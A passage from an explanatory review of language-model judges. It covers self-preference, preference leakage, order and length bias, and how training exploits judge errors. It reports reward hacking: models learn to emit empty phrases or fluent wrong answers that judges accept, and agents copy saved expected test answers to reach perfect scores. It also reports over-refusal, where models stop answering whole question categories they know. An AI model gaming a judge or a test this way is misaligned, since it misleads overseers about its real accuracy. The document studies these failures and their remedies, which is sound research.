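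Subtracting the baseline does not seem to remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the target, so a judge that favors long answers will pick the target no more often than one that favors short answers. If that judge also writes long answers, it will still pick its own more often, and the method will count this as self-preference. The baseline mainly corrects for verdicts that change with the order of the answers. The results also depend on two models' judgments of whether answers are equal in quality, although three experts agreed with these judgments in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

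To reduce the bias, the researchers had four of the most biased models choose between the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer chosen on most of these criteria won. This lowered the bias by 31.5% on average. Much of that came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, while the other three models' bias fell by less than 20% on average. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict did not reliably help and sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Reasoning may have helped on questions with an answer key because it can uncover a mistake, whereas two equally good replies to an everyday request may contain no mistakes.

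### Familiar style and shared errors

A model can prefer its own writing without recognising it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity when it judges them, and answers by a similar model may have the same advantage.

A model can also favor its own answers because it makes the same errors when judging as when answering. A model that has wrongly learned that boiling an egg for twelve minutes gives a soft yolk will approve that answer in any style. Removing stylistic cues should therefore reduce the bias that comes from style, but not the bias that comes from shared errors.

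### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that was trained on the judge's own answers. In *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 requests. The researchers fine-tuned copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the fine-tuned models against one another.

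The leakage score measures how much more often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that. The leakage score is the average of this 20% and the corresponding figure for Gemini's student.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
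|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but all the large scores involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have a low score as a pair simply because they favor similar answers. The experiments on related judges, mixed training data and training methods used only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The score was 23.6% when the teachers themselves judged these students. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are from older series. Leakage also grew with the share of the training data that came from the teacher, with no safe threshold.

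The most relevant result for models that learn from verdicts is that the score was only 5.2% when the teachers compared answers and the students learned from those preferences through DPO. Copying a teacher's answers seems to pass on much more of its style than learning from its preferences does.

The judges were no better than chance at identifying their students' answers, so recognition cannot easily explain this bias. A small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, which means their answers did contain traces of the teachers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove differences in style, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

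Leakage makes published win rates less reliable. A student can gain several points from having its teacher as the judge, and readers often can't tell because developers seldom disclose all their training data. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, with LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models, which they treat as students of GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2 than on LMArena. Three models are too few to show how much leakage distorts such rankings, and the two tests also use different questions.

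They also tested several remedies on pairs of answers that people had already judged. They measured how often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a student's answer, minus how often it wrongly rejected one. This difference was 17.8 without a remedy, 18.3 with instructions intended to reduce the bias, and 15.6 with written reasoning. Paraphrasing the answers did not help here either. Correcting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples worked best, reducing the difference to 7.3.

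### Order, length and tone

A judge can be biased by the order in which it sees two answers, whoever wrote them. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries in 2024, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that this bias has almost disappeared, and finds it in none of five language-model judges from 2026. For judges that still have it, developers can show each pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdict changes, or reward consistent verdicts during training, as with J1.

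Answer length still biases judges. All five of the 2026 judges showed bias in a test that made the better answer wordier. A judge can err in either direction, by rewarding padding or by penalising useful detail. Length-controlled win rates limit the effect, as do preference pairs that favour shorter answers, which Meta-Rewarding uses.

Judges can also favor an answer for its style rather than its substance. The 2026 judges were still sensitive to emotional tone and appeals to authority. Differences between the questions explained 90% of the variation in how often a change of tone altered a verdict. Some rewritten answers changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, so a majority vote among several judges would often repeat the mistake. Rewriting both answers in the same plain style addresses the bias more directly, though the mixed results on preference leakage suggest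 that it won't always work.

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge what to ignore. One such instruction, reproduced in *TrustJudge* (2025), is to disregard the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. But GPT-4's continued preference for its student models shows that a judge may not be able to follow such an instruction.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

Even an unbiased model can miss a wrong answer if it lacks the knowledge to spot it. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this with 160 business and finance questions written by professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts marked 1,200 answers by six models as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference answer, with a reference they had written, or with one written by a person.

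The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o compared pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, using its own answer as the reference. Its kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had got wrong. Human-written references restored much of the lost agreement. With them, the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o without them.

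The next table covers only questions that GPT-4o could answer, and shows how the kind of reference affected agreement with the experts.

| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked | 0.61 |
| Taken from another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

Judges did worse with a wrong reference answer than with none. This is a risk for judges such as J1, which write their own reference before giving a verdict. Established tests can also contain wrong references. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references for the MT-Bench questions they used had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

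What a judge model has learned can interfere with its grading, even when it is supposed to grade against a reference answer. Dongryeol Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that judges' scores became unreliable when the reference conflicted with what the model had learned. A correct reference might cause the same problem if the model has learned something false.

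A model can sometimes judge answers to problems it can't reliably solve. GPT-4o, for example, gave useful verdicts on integrals, but an integral can be checked by differentiating the answer, and a finance question may offer no similar shortcut.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its verdicts with true labels can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. For example, if measuring a model's accuracy precisely enough would take 1,000 expert grades, doing so with the help of the model's own verdicts would still require at least 500, however many verdicts were added.

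### Checking by another model family

A judge from another model family may know things that the answering model does not, and may make different mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared models checking their own answers, answers from models in the same family and answers from models in other families. The study covered 37 models and nine tests in mathematics, logic, puzzles and factual knowledge, and measured how much filtering by each judge would raise the share of right answers.

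Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong answers, but slightly fewer wrong answers from other families. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions more closely resembled their own. This fits both explanations of self-preference, since similar solutions may share a style, an error or both.

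Reinforcement learning on reasoning seems to widen the gap between how well models judge other models' answers and how well they judge their own. After such training, Qwen models solved more problems and became better at judging answers from other model families, but they gained less from checking their own. Lu and colleagues suggest that the trained models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. A second check by the same model may then find little that the first one missed. This could explain why Song and colleagues, who studied older base models, found that self-checking became more useful as models grew.

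Judges' advantage in checking other families' answers may come partly from how the study averaged its results. A strong judge's score for other families includes its verdicts on much weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to find. Its score for its own answers covers only a strong model's mistakes. A fairer test would compare judges of similar ability on the same answers.

In all three arrangements, gains were also larger for mathematics, sudoku and logic problems than for questions about specialised or everyday knowledge. Song and colleagues had found something similar with trivia.

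## What a model learns from a judge's mistakes

Researchers usually measure a judge's biases on a fixed set of answers, but training changes the answers a model gives. Accepted answers become more common whether they are right or wrong, so the judge accepts a growing share of the wrong answers that remain. The judge's error rate can therefore rise during training even if the judge itself doesn't change.

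### How far a judge overstates accuracy

Without an answer key, developers see only the share of answers that the judge accepts. As in the gap formula, let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *t* the judge's true-positive rate and *f* its false-positive rate. Then:

share accepted = pt + (1 − p)f

The model's true accuracy is *p*, so the judge overstates it by:

excess = (1 − p)f − p(1 − t)

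In words, this is (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate. The first term is the share of answers the judge wrongly accepts, and the second is the share it wrongly rejects.

In the earlier example, 40 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It wrongly accepts 18 answers and wrongly rejects 8, so the measured accuracy is 50%, which is 10 points too high. Now suppose training leaves the true accuracy at 40% but makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that the judge accepts 90% of them. It then wrongly accepts 54 answers and still wrongly rejects 8, so the measured accuracy is 86%, which is 46 points too high. A developer who saw only the verdicts would think the training had worked. Filtering out the rejected answers would now do harm, because only 37% of the accepted answers would be right, compared with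 40% of all answers.

The excess can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, which is 60 points for this model but only 5 for one that is right 95% of the time. A small excess doesn't prove the judge is accurate, because its two kinds of error can cancel out. If the example judge wrongly accepted only 8 answers, it would report the correct 40%, although 16 of its 100 verdicts would be wrong.

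### How training finds the errors

Training reinforces a kind of wrong answer only if the model writes it and the judge accepts it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict which error a model will exploit first by multiplying how often the model writes it by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a model writes 256 answers in each training step. One kind of wrong answer makes up 2% of them, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, which gives about three undeserved rewards per step. Another kind makes up 0.5%, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, which gives about one. The model should exploit the first kind sooner, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

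Lyu and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using judges that checked its answers to mathematics problems against a reference answer. The model learned to exploit an error in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first error it exploited had the highest product in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. Developers could therefore estimate both rates before training and deal with the most dangerous error first. The setting was artificial, though, because the model almost never made these errors by itself and the researchers had added them to its earlier training examples. Without those additions, they saw no exploitation within 300 training steps.

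Exploitation also happened only on hard problems, because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others for the same question. If the judge accepts one wrong answer and rejects the other seven in the group, the accepted answer gets an advantage seven times as large as it would on an easy problem where the judge also accepts six right answers.

A model can also find such an error without help. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run in which the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the model had stopped solving problems and wrote only opening phrases such as "Solution". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rewarded these phrases even though it was given the reference answer. The researchers then submitted ten empty phrases and symbols as answers to questions from five test sets. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 67% of the time, GPT-4o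 15% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12%.

Anyone reading such answers will notice the problem at once, but fluent wrong answers are harder to catch. In one example from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model gets every step right until the last, where it gives the total as 31 instead of 41, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepts the answer.

Wang trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K with frozen Qwen judges that saw no reference answer. The table gives results before training and after 150 steps on 200 problems not used in training. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

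| Answering model | Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5 | 7 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

The judges accepted more answers in every row, but the models did not become more accurate. Larger judges limited the damage. Across the 12 pairings Wang tested, no model gained more than 4 points on average at any stage of training.

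As a control, Wang used an answer key as the reward. The larger model then gained about 5 points, so its lack of progress with the judges was due to them, not the training method. The smaller model made no clear gain even with the key, but its accuracy stayed close to the starting level, so the judges probably caused the falls to 25% and 9%.

### When the model judges itself

Self-judging can go wrong in the same way. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K problems and judge its own answers without a reference answer. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, and Zhou used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou measured accuracy on 1,319 other problems using an answer key that the judge never saw.

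The share of answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The gap between the two reached 74 points, close to the maximum of 80 possible at that accuracy. The answers had changed as well as the judge. On a subset of 128 problems, Zhou had the original model judge wrong answers from before and after training, and it accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. The newly accepted answers were shorter on average and neatly set out, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

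When Zhou rewarded answers for matching the answer key instead of using the judge's verdicts, the excess barely changed and accuracy rose by 3 points. Everything else in the training was the same, so the judge's verdicts caused the excess.

Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. The table shows how often each judge accepted the model's wrong answers on the full test set.

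| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all required to agree | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the training run that changed the joint verdict least. Over three runs, the three judges together accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average after training.

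Zhou describes this as a blind spot that all such judges share. The judges tend to accept the same wrong answers, but that explains only part of the result. Even if their errors had been independent, they would have jointly accepted 47% of the wrong answers in this run, because each accepted so many. Llama and Gemma were poor judges of these answers even before training. A panel of judges that each accepted 10% of wrong answers would be a fairer test of whether model families share the same errors.

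The very large excess also depends on the conditions. Zhou made the model answer in a fixed format with its reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy low. When models could reason at length, they were right 76% to 88% of the time before training, and the excess afterwards was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model was right 89% of the time and the judge slightly understated its accuracy. When Gemma 3 12B both answered and judged, training raised the acceptance rate in three of five runs and left it roughly unchanged in the other two.

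Accuracy can also be low without an artificial format. Zhou also had a 1.7-billion-parameter model reason freely about programming problems, write 16 programs for each, and choose among them by its own verdicts, which is best-of-N selection with no training. The excess rose from 20 points with one program per problem to 59 points with 16, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

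These results are compatible with the gains Simonds and colleagues reported from self-assigned rewards. Their judge accepted only about 10% of wrong integrals at the start, while Qwen3-4B accepted 65% of its own wrong answers before any training.

### Making the judge answer first

A judge can read a finished solution line by line and find nothing that looks wrong, even when the answer is wrong. Telling it to be more careful doesn't help much. When Zhou instructed Qwen3-4B to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers after training.

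The remedy is to make the judge write its own final answer before it compares anything, and to have a program accept the candidate only if the two answers match. The same model then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers in the 128-problem test, even though it could still see the candidate. Hiding the candidate completely worked about as well, with the judge accepting 1.0% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones on the full test set.

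Zhou gives a simple reason. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the candidate, it can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake itself. This means that:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems

The judge solved about 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 7%. Under the earlier instruction, the rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit. The judge was therefore either swayed by the answer it was judging or not actually solving the problem.

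This result is less surprising given that Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% in the restricted format it used to answer them. The judge's answers were almost as good as an answer key. In ordinary self-judging, the model may be no better at solving the problem as a judge than when it answered, and it may then make the same mistake again.

The programming test confirms that the judge must be able to solve the problem for the method to work. When the 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own solution before choosing among 16 programs, its excess fell from 38 to 23 points. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge's excess rose from 59 to 64 points because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also requires final answers that a program can compare, which essays and medical advice don't have.

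When used as a training reward, the version that hides the candidate accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. It kept the model from learning to deceive the judge, but the model's accuracy in mathematics hardly changed after two rounds of training.

### Learning to refuse a category

Judges also reject right answers, and training can spread that error too. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied this across 814 training runs with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models answered short factual questions from memory or replied "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. Answering therefore earned more on average only if the judge was more likely to accept the answer than to reject it.

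The judges gave each answer a probability of being correct. With the usual threshold of 50%, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned to answer almost everything. The researchers therefore also raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of answers, which required a threshold of 98%. The judge then rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96% probability of being correct.

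Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, and the strict judge rejected 11 of the 12. Before training, Llama had also correctly answered 187 other questions about former states. After training, it replied "I don't know" to 98% of them, including those about the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, but to only 1% of the questions about present-day capitals it knew. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the former states it had refused to answer about, so it had not forgotten most of the answers.

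To test whether those few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts. They copied a Mistral judge's rejections onto the training questions and changed only the verdicts on the 12 former-state answers. With none of the 12 rejected, Llama refused to give 31% of the other former-state capitals it knew. With four rejected, it refused 85%, and with all 12 rejected, it refused 97%. This is strong evidence that a few verdicts can determine how a model treats a whole category.

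The 98% figure comes from a very strict judge. Llama's answers were right 83% of the time before training, so a judge that accepts only 35% of them has to reject more than half of the right ones. At a milder threshold, each judge accepted as many answers as an answer key would. Llama then refused 42% and 38% of the former-state capitals it knew with two of the four judges tested, and 7% and 3% with the other two. Single runs with the first two judges ranged from 10% to 68%. In the control at this threshold, changing the same 12 verdicts from accepted to rejected still raised refusals from 5% to 90%.

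The judge's correct verdicts on single answers had much less effect on new questions. The researchers compared each trained model with a simple baseline that samples 32 answers per question from the untrained model and replies "I don't know" where those answers agree least. The baseline gives that reply as often as the trained model does. Models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than the baseline on a 100-point scale. Models trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge scored 0.3 points higher, and those trained with a judge that saw the reference answer scored 1.0 points higher, but neither gain is clear. Yue and Vance estimate that the grader's knowledge corrects about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

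Wrong verdicts on single answers likewise had little effect beyond the training questions. On those questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points. A model that learns that one wrong capital earns a reward can't use this to answer a question about another country. But a preference for long answers can apply to any question, and it carried over to new questions in all eight runs that rewarded length.

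These findings may not apply to mathematics, because a way of checking a calculation is useful in many problems, while a fact about one country is little help with questions about another. The training also strongly penalized moving away from the original model, which limited how much the model could learn from any grader.

### Rewarding the majority answer

If a grader's knowledge adds so little, a model might do nearly as well without a judge. Yue and Vance tested this with a reward based on agreement among the model's own answers:

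1. Before training, the model answers each question 32 times.
2. If at least 20 of the answers agree, that answer becomes the key for the question.
3. Otherwise, the only reply that earns anything is "I don't know".
4. Training then proceeds as it would with an ordinary answer key.

Across six combinations of model and question set, this reward gave scores within 0.2 points of the answer key on average. The models refused to give 9% to 11% of the former-state capitals they had known. Under the strict Qwen judge, Qwen refused 82% and Llama 98%. The method needs no labels for the training questions, and it needs only one round of sampling instead of a verdict on every answer during training.

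The method depends on the model being right when its answers agree. In one of the six combinations, Qwen's answers were right only half the time even when 29 of 32 agreed. A cut-off of 20 therefore rewarded many wrong answers, and the model scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Raising the cut-off to 27 removed the difference. Developers still need some questions with known answers to choose the cut-off, but far fewer than they would need for training.

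A majority vote also can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. Graders with more knowledge had some advantage. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a judge earned 2.0 points more than the vote, and the judge with reference answers earned 3.1 more. The vote matched the answer key partly because the key was flawed on one of the question sets.

### More judges and better judges

Judges from other model families are a much weaker safeguard once the answering model trains on their joint verdict. Adding them seems natural because Lu and colleagues found that models filter other families' answers better than their own. But when Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judges accepted, the share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. A fourth judge, Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers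 (85%, up from 56%).

A jury did not prevent the refusals either. Yue and Vance combined five judges from different developers by majority vote and made the jury as strict as the single judges. It rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 former-state answers, and the trained models refused to name 85% to 95% of the other capitals they had previously been able to name. The jury distinguished right from wrong answers better than any of its members, but this did not help here because most of the judges rejected answers in the same category.

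Asking one judge several times is even less promising. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason in writing and took the majority of five verdicts on the empty answers. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate from 67% to 51% but raised the 7-billion-parameter version's rate from 13% to 40%.

A stronger judge can be worth the cost. In Wang's experiments, the largest Qwen judge prevented a fall in accuracy. In Yue and Vance's, no model trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge refused to name a former state's capital that it had known. Yue and Vance's comparison is not entirely fair, because the strict 35% limit did not apply to Sonnet. When the limit applied to the judge with reference answers, the models trained with that judge also refused to name capitals they had known.

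Developers can also retrain a judge on the errors they have found. Zhao and colleagues had a model write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it as a wrong answer. They added these examples to 160,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge on the combined set. It then accepted the ten empty answers 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case, and its agreement with people on ordinary answers remained high. Much of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, since a judge trained on those alone accepted the empty answers 1.1% of the time on average. The new examples helped most in the worst case, where that judge's rate was 11.5%.

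This evidence concerns a fixed list of phrases, and training may find errors that nobody has listed. Higher accuracy on ordinary answers does not protect against this. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a more accurate version that other researchers had fine-tuned from it. On hard problems, the answering model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one, because the fine-tuned judge accepted some empty answers far more often. After retraining a judge, developers therefore need to test it again for such errors as well as for accuracy.

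Rewriting the judge's instructions has a poor record too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) tried to bring a code-quality judge's scores closer to reference scores. Exact agreement fell from 46.3% to 42.6% after four rounds of tighter definitions, scoring caps and verification steps. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before the score then raised agreement to 51.9%, without any change to the criteria. Most of the reference scores came from a model calibrated to human scores, so these figures only partly measure agreement with people.

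### Checks the judge cannot override

Wahi's report describes systems in which one language model rewrites another's instructions and a judge decides whether the result is better. No model's weights change, but the process still favours whatever the judge accepts. In one case, the rewritten instructions made an agent fill its explanations with terms that helped them pass. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent found defects no more accurately.

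Other failures had little to do with the judge's opinions. Some agents found saved results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers, scoring 47 out of 47 on a set of contract cases. Without access to those files, the same system scored 68.1%. The perfect score exposed the copying because one case contained a mistake that made it impossible to pass honestly. Wahi now includes such cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

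Wahi mainly recommends that the judge advise but not decide. The system first checks each change against fixed rules, and the judge can't overrule a rejection. If the pass rate falls after a change, the system reverses it. Over about 50 rounds, these rules and tests blocked or reversed 13 changes, including one that would have lowered a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The report comes from the system's own developer, and most of its test sets have fewer than 20 cases, so it is better evidence that these failures happen than of how well the safeguards work.

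The most reliable way to detect an inflated score is to compare the judge's verdicts with true grades on answers not used in training. With 100 expert grades, the margin of error on an accuracy of 20% is about 8 points, so inflation of 74 points would be obvious. Inflation of 9 points would be hard to establish with so few grades and might take several hundred.

The held-out grades must also stay out of the optimisation. If developers try many versions and keep the one with the best held-out score, they start selecting for luck on those questions. Wahi's system reports only the overall held-out pass rate, not the individual failures. On the largest test set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the 19 held-out ones. This suggests a real improvement, though 19 cases is a small sample.

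An overall score can also fail to show that a model has mostly stopped answering one kind of question. Per 100 new questions, Llama and Qwen models trained with strict judges refused to answer 25.5 whose answers they had known. Models trained with equally frequent random rejections refused a similar number, 26.6, but only the judges caused models to stop giving most capitals of former states. Yue and Vance recommend counting rejections by kind of question before training, using answers that the untrained model gives consistently, and then counting refusals by kind of question after training.

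Held-out checks find a problem but don't correct the reward. To correct it, developers can use an answer key on part of the training data. Moonshot did this to keep Kimi K2's critic accurate, and Qi and colleagues found that true labels helped most on the harder puzzles. The judge still scores the rest of the data, so a bias that doesn't affect the questions with a key can survive.

Answer keys also contain errors. On one set of questions, the key used by Yue and Vance rejected more than a third of the right answers because they were worded differently from the reference. Four of six Qwen models trained with it ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. In one of Wahi's systems, a faulty label marked a contract without mandatory tax clauses as compliant. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge followed the label and counted the report as a mistake, and the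 optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.
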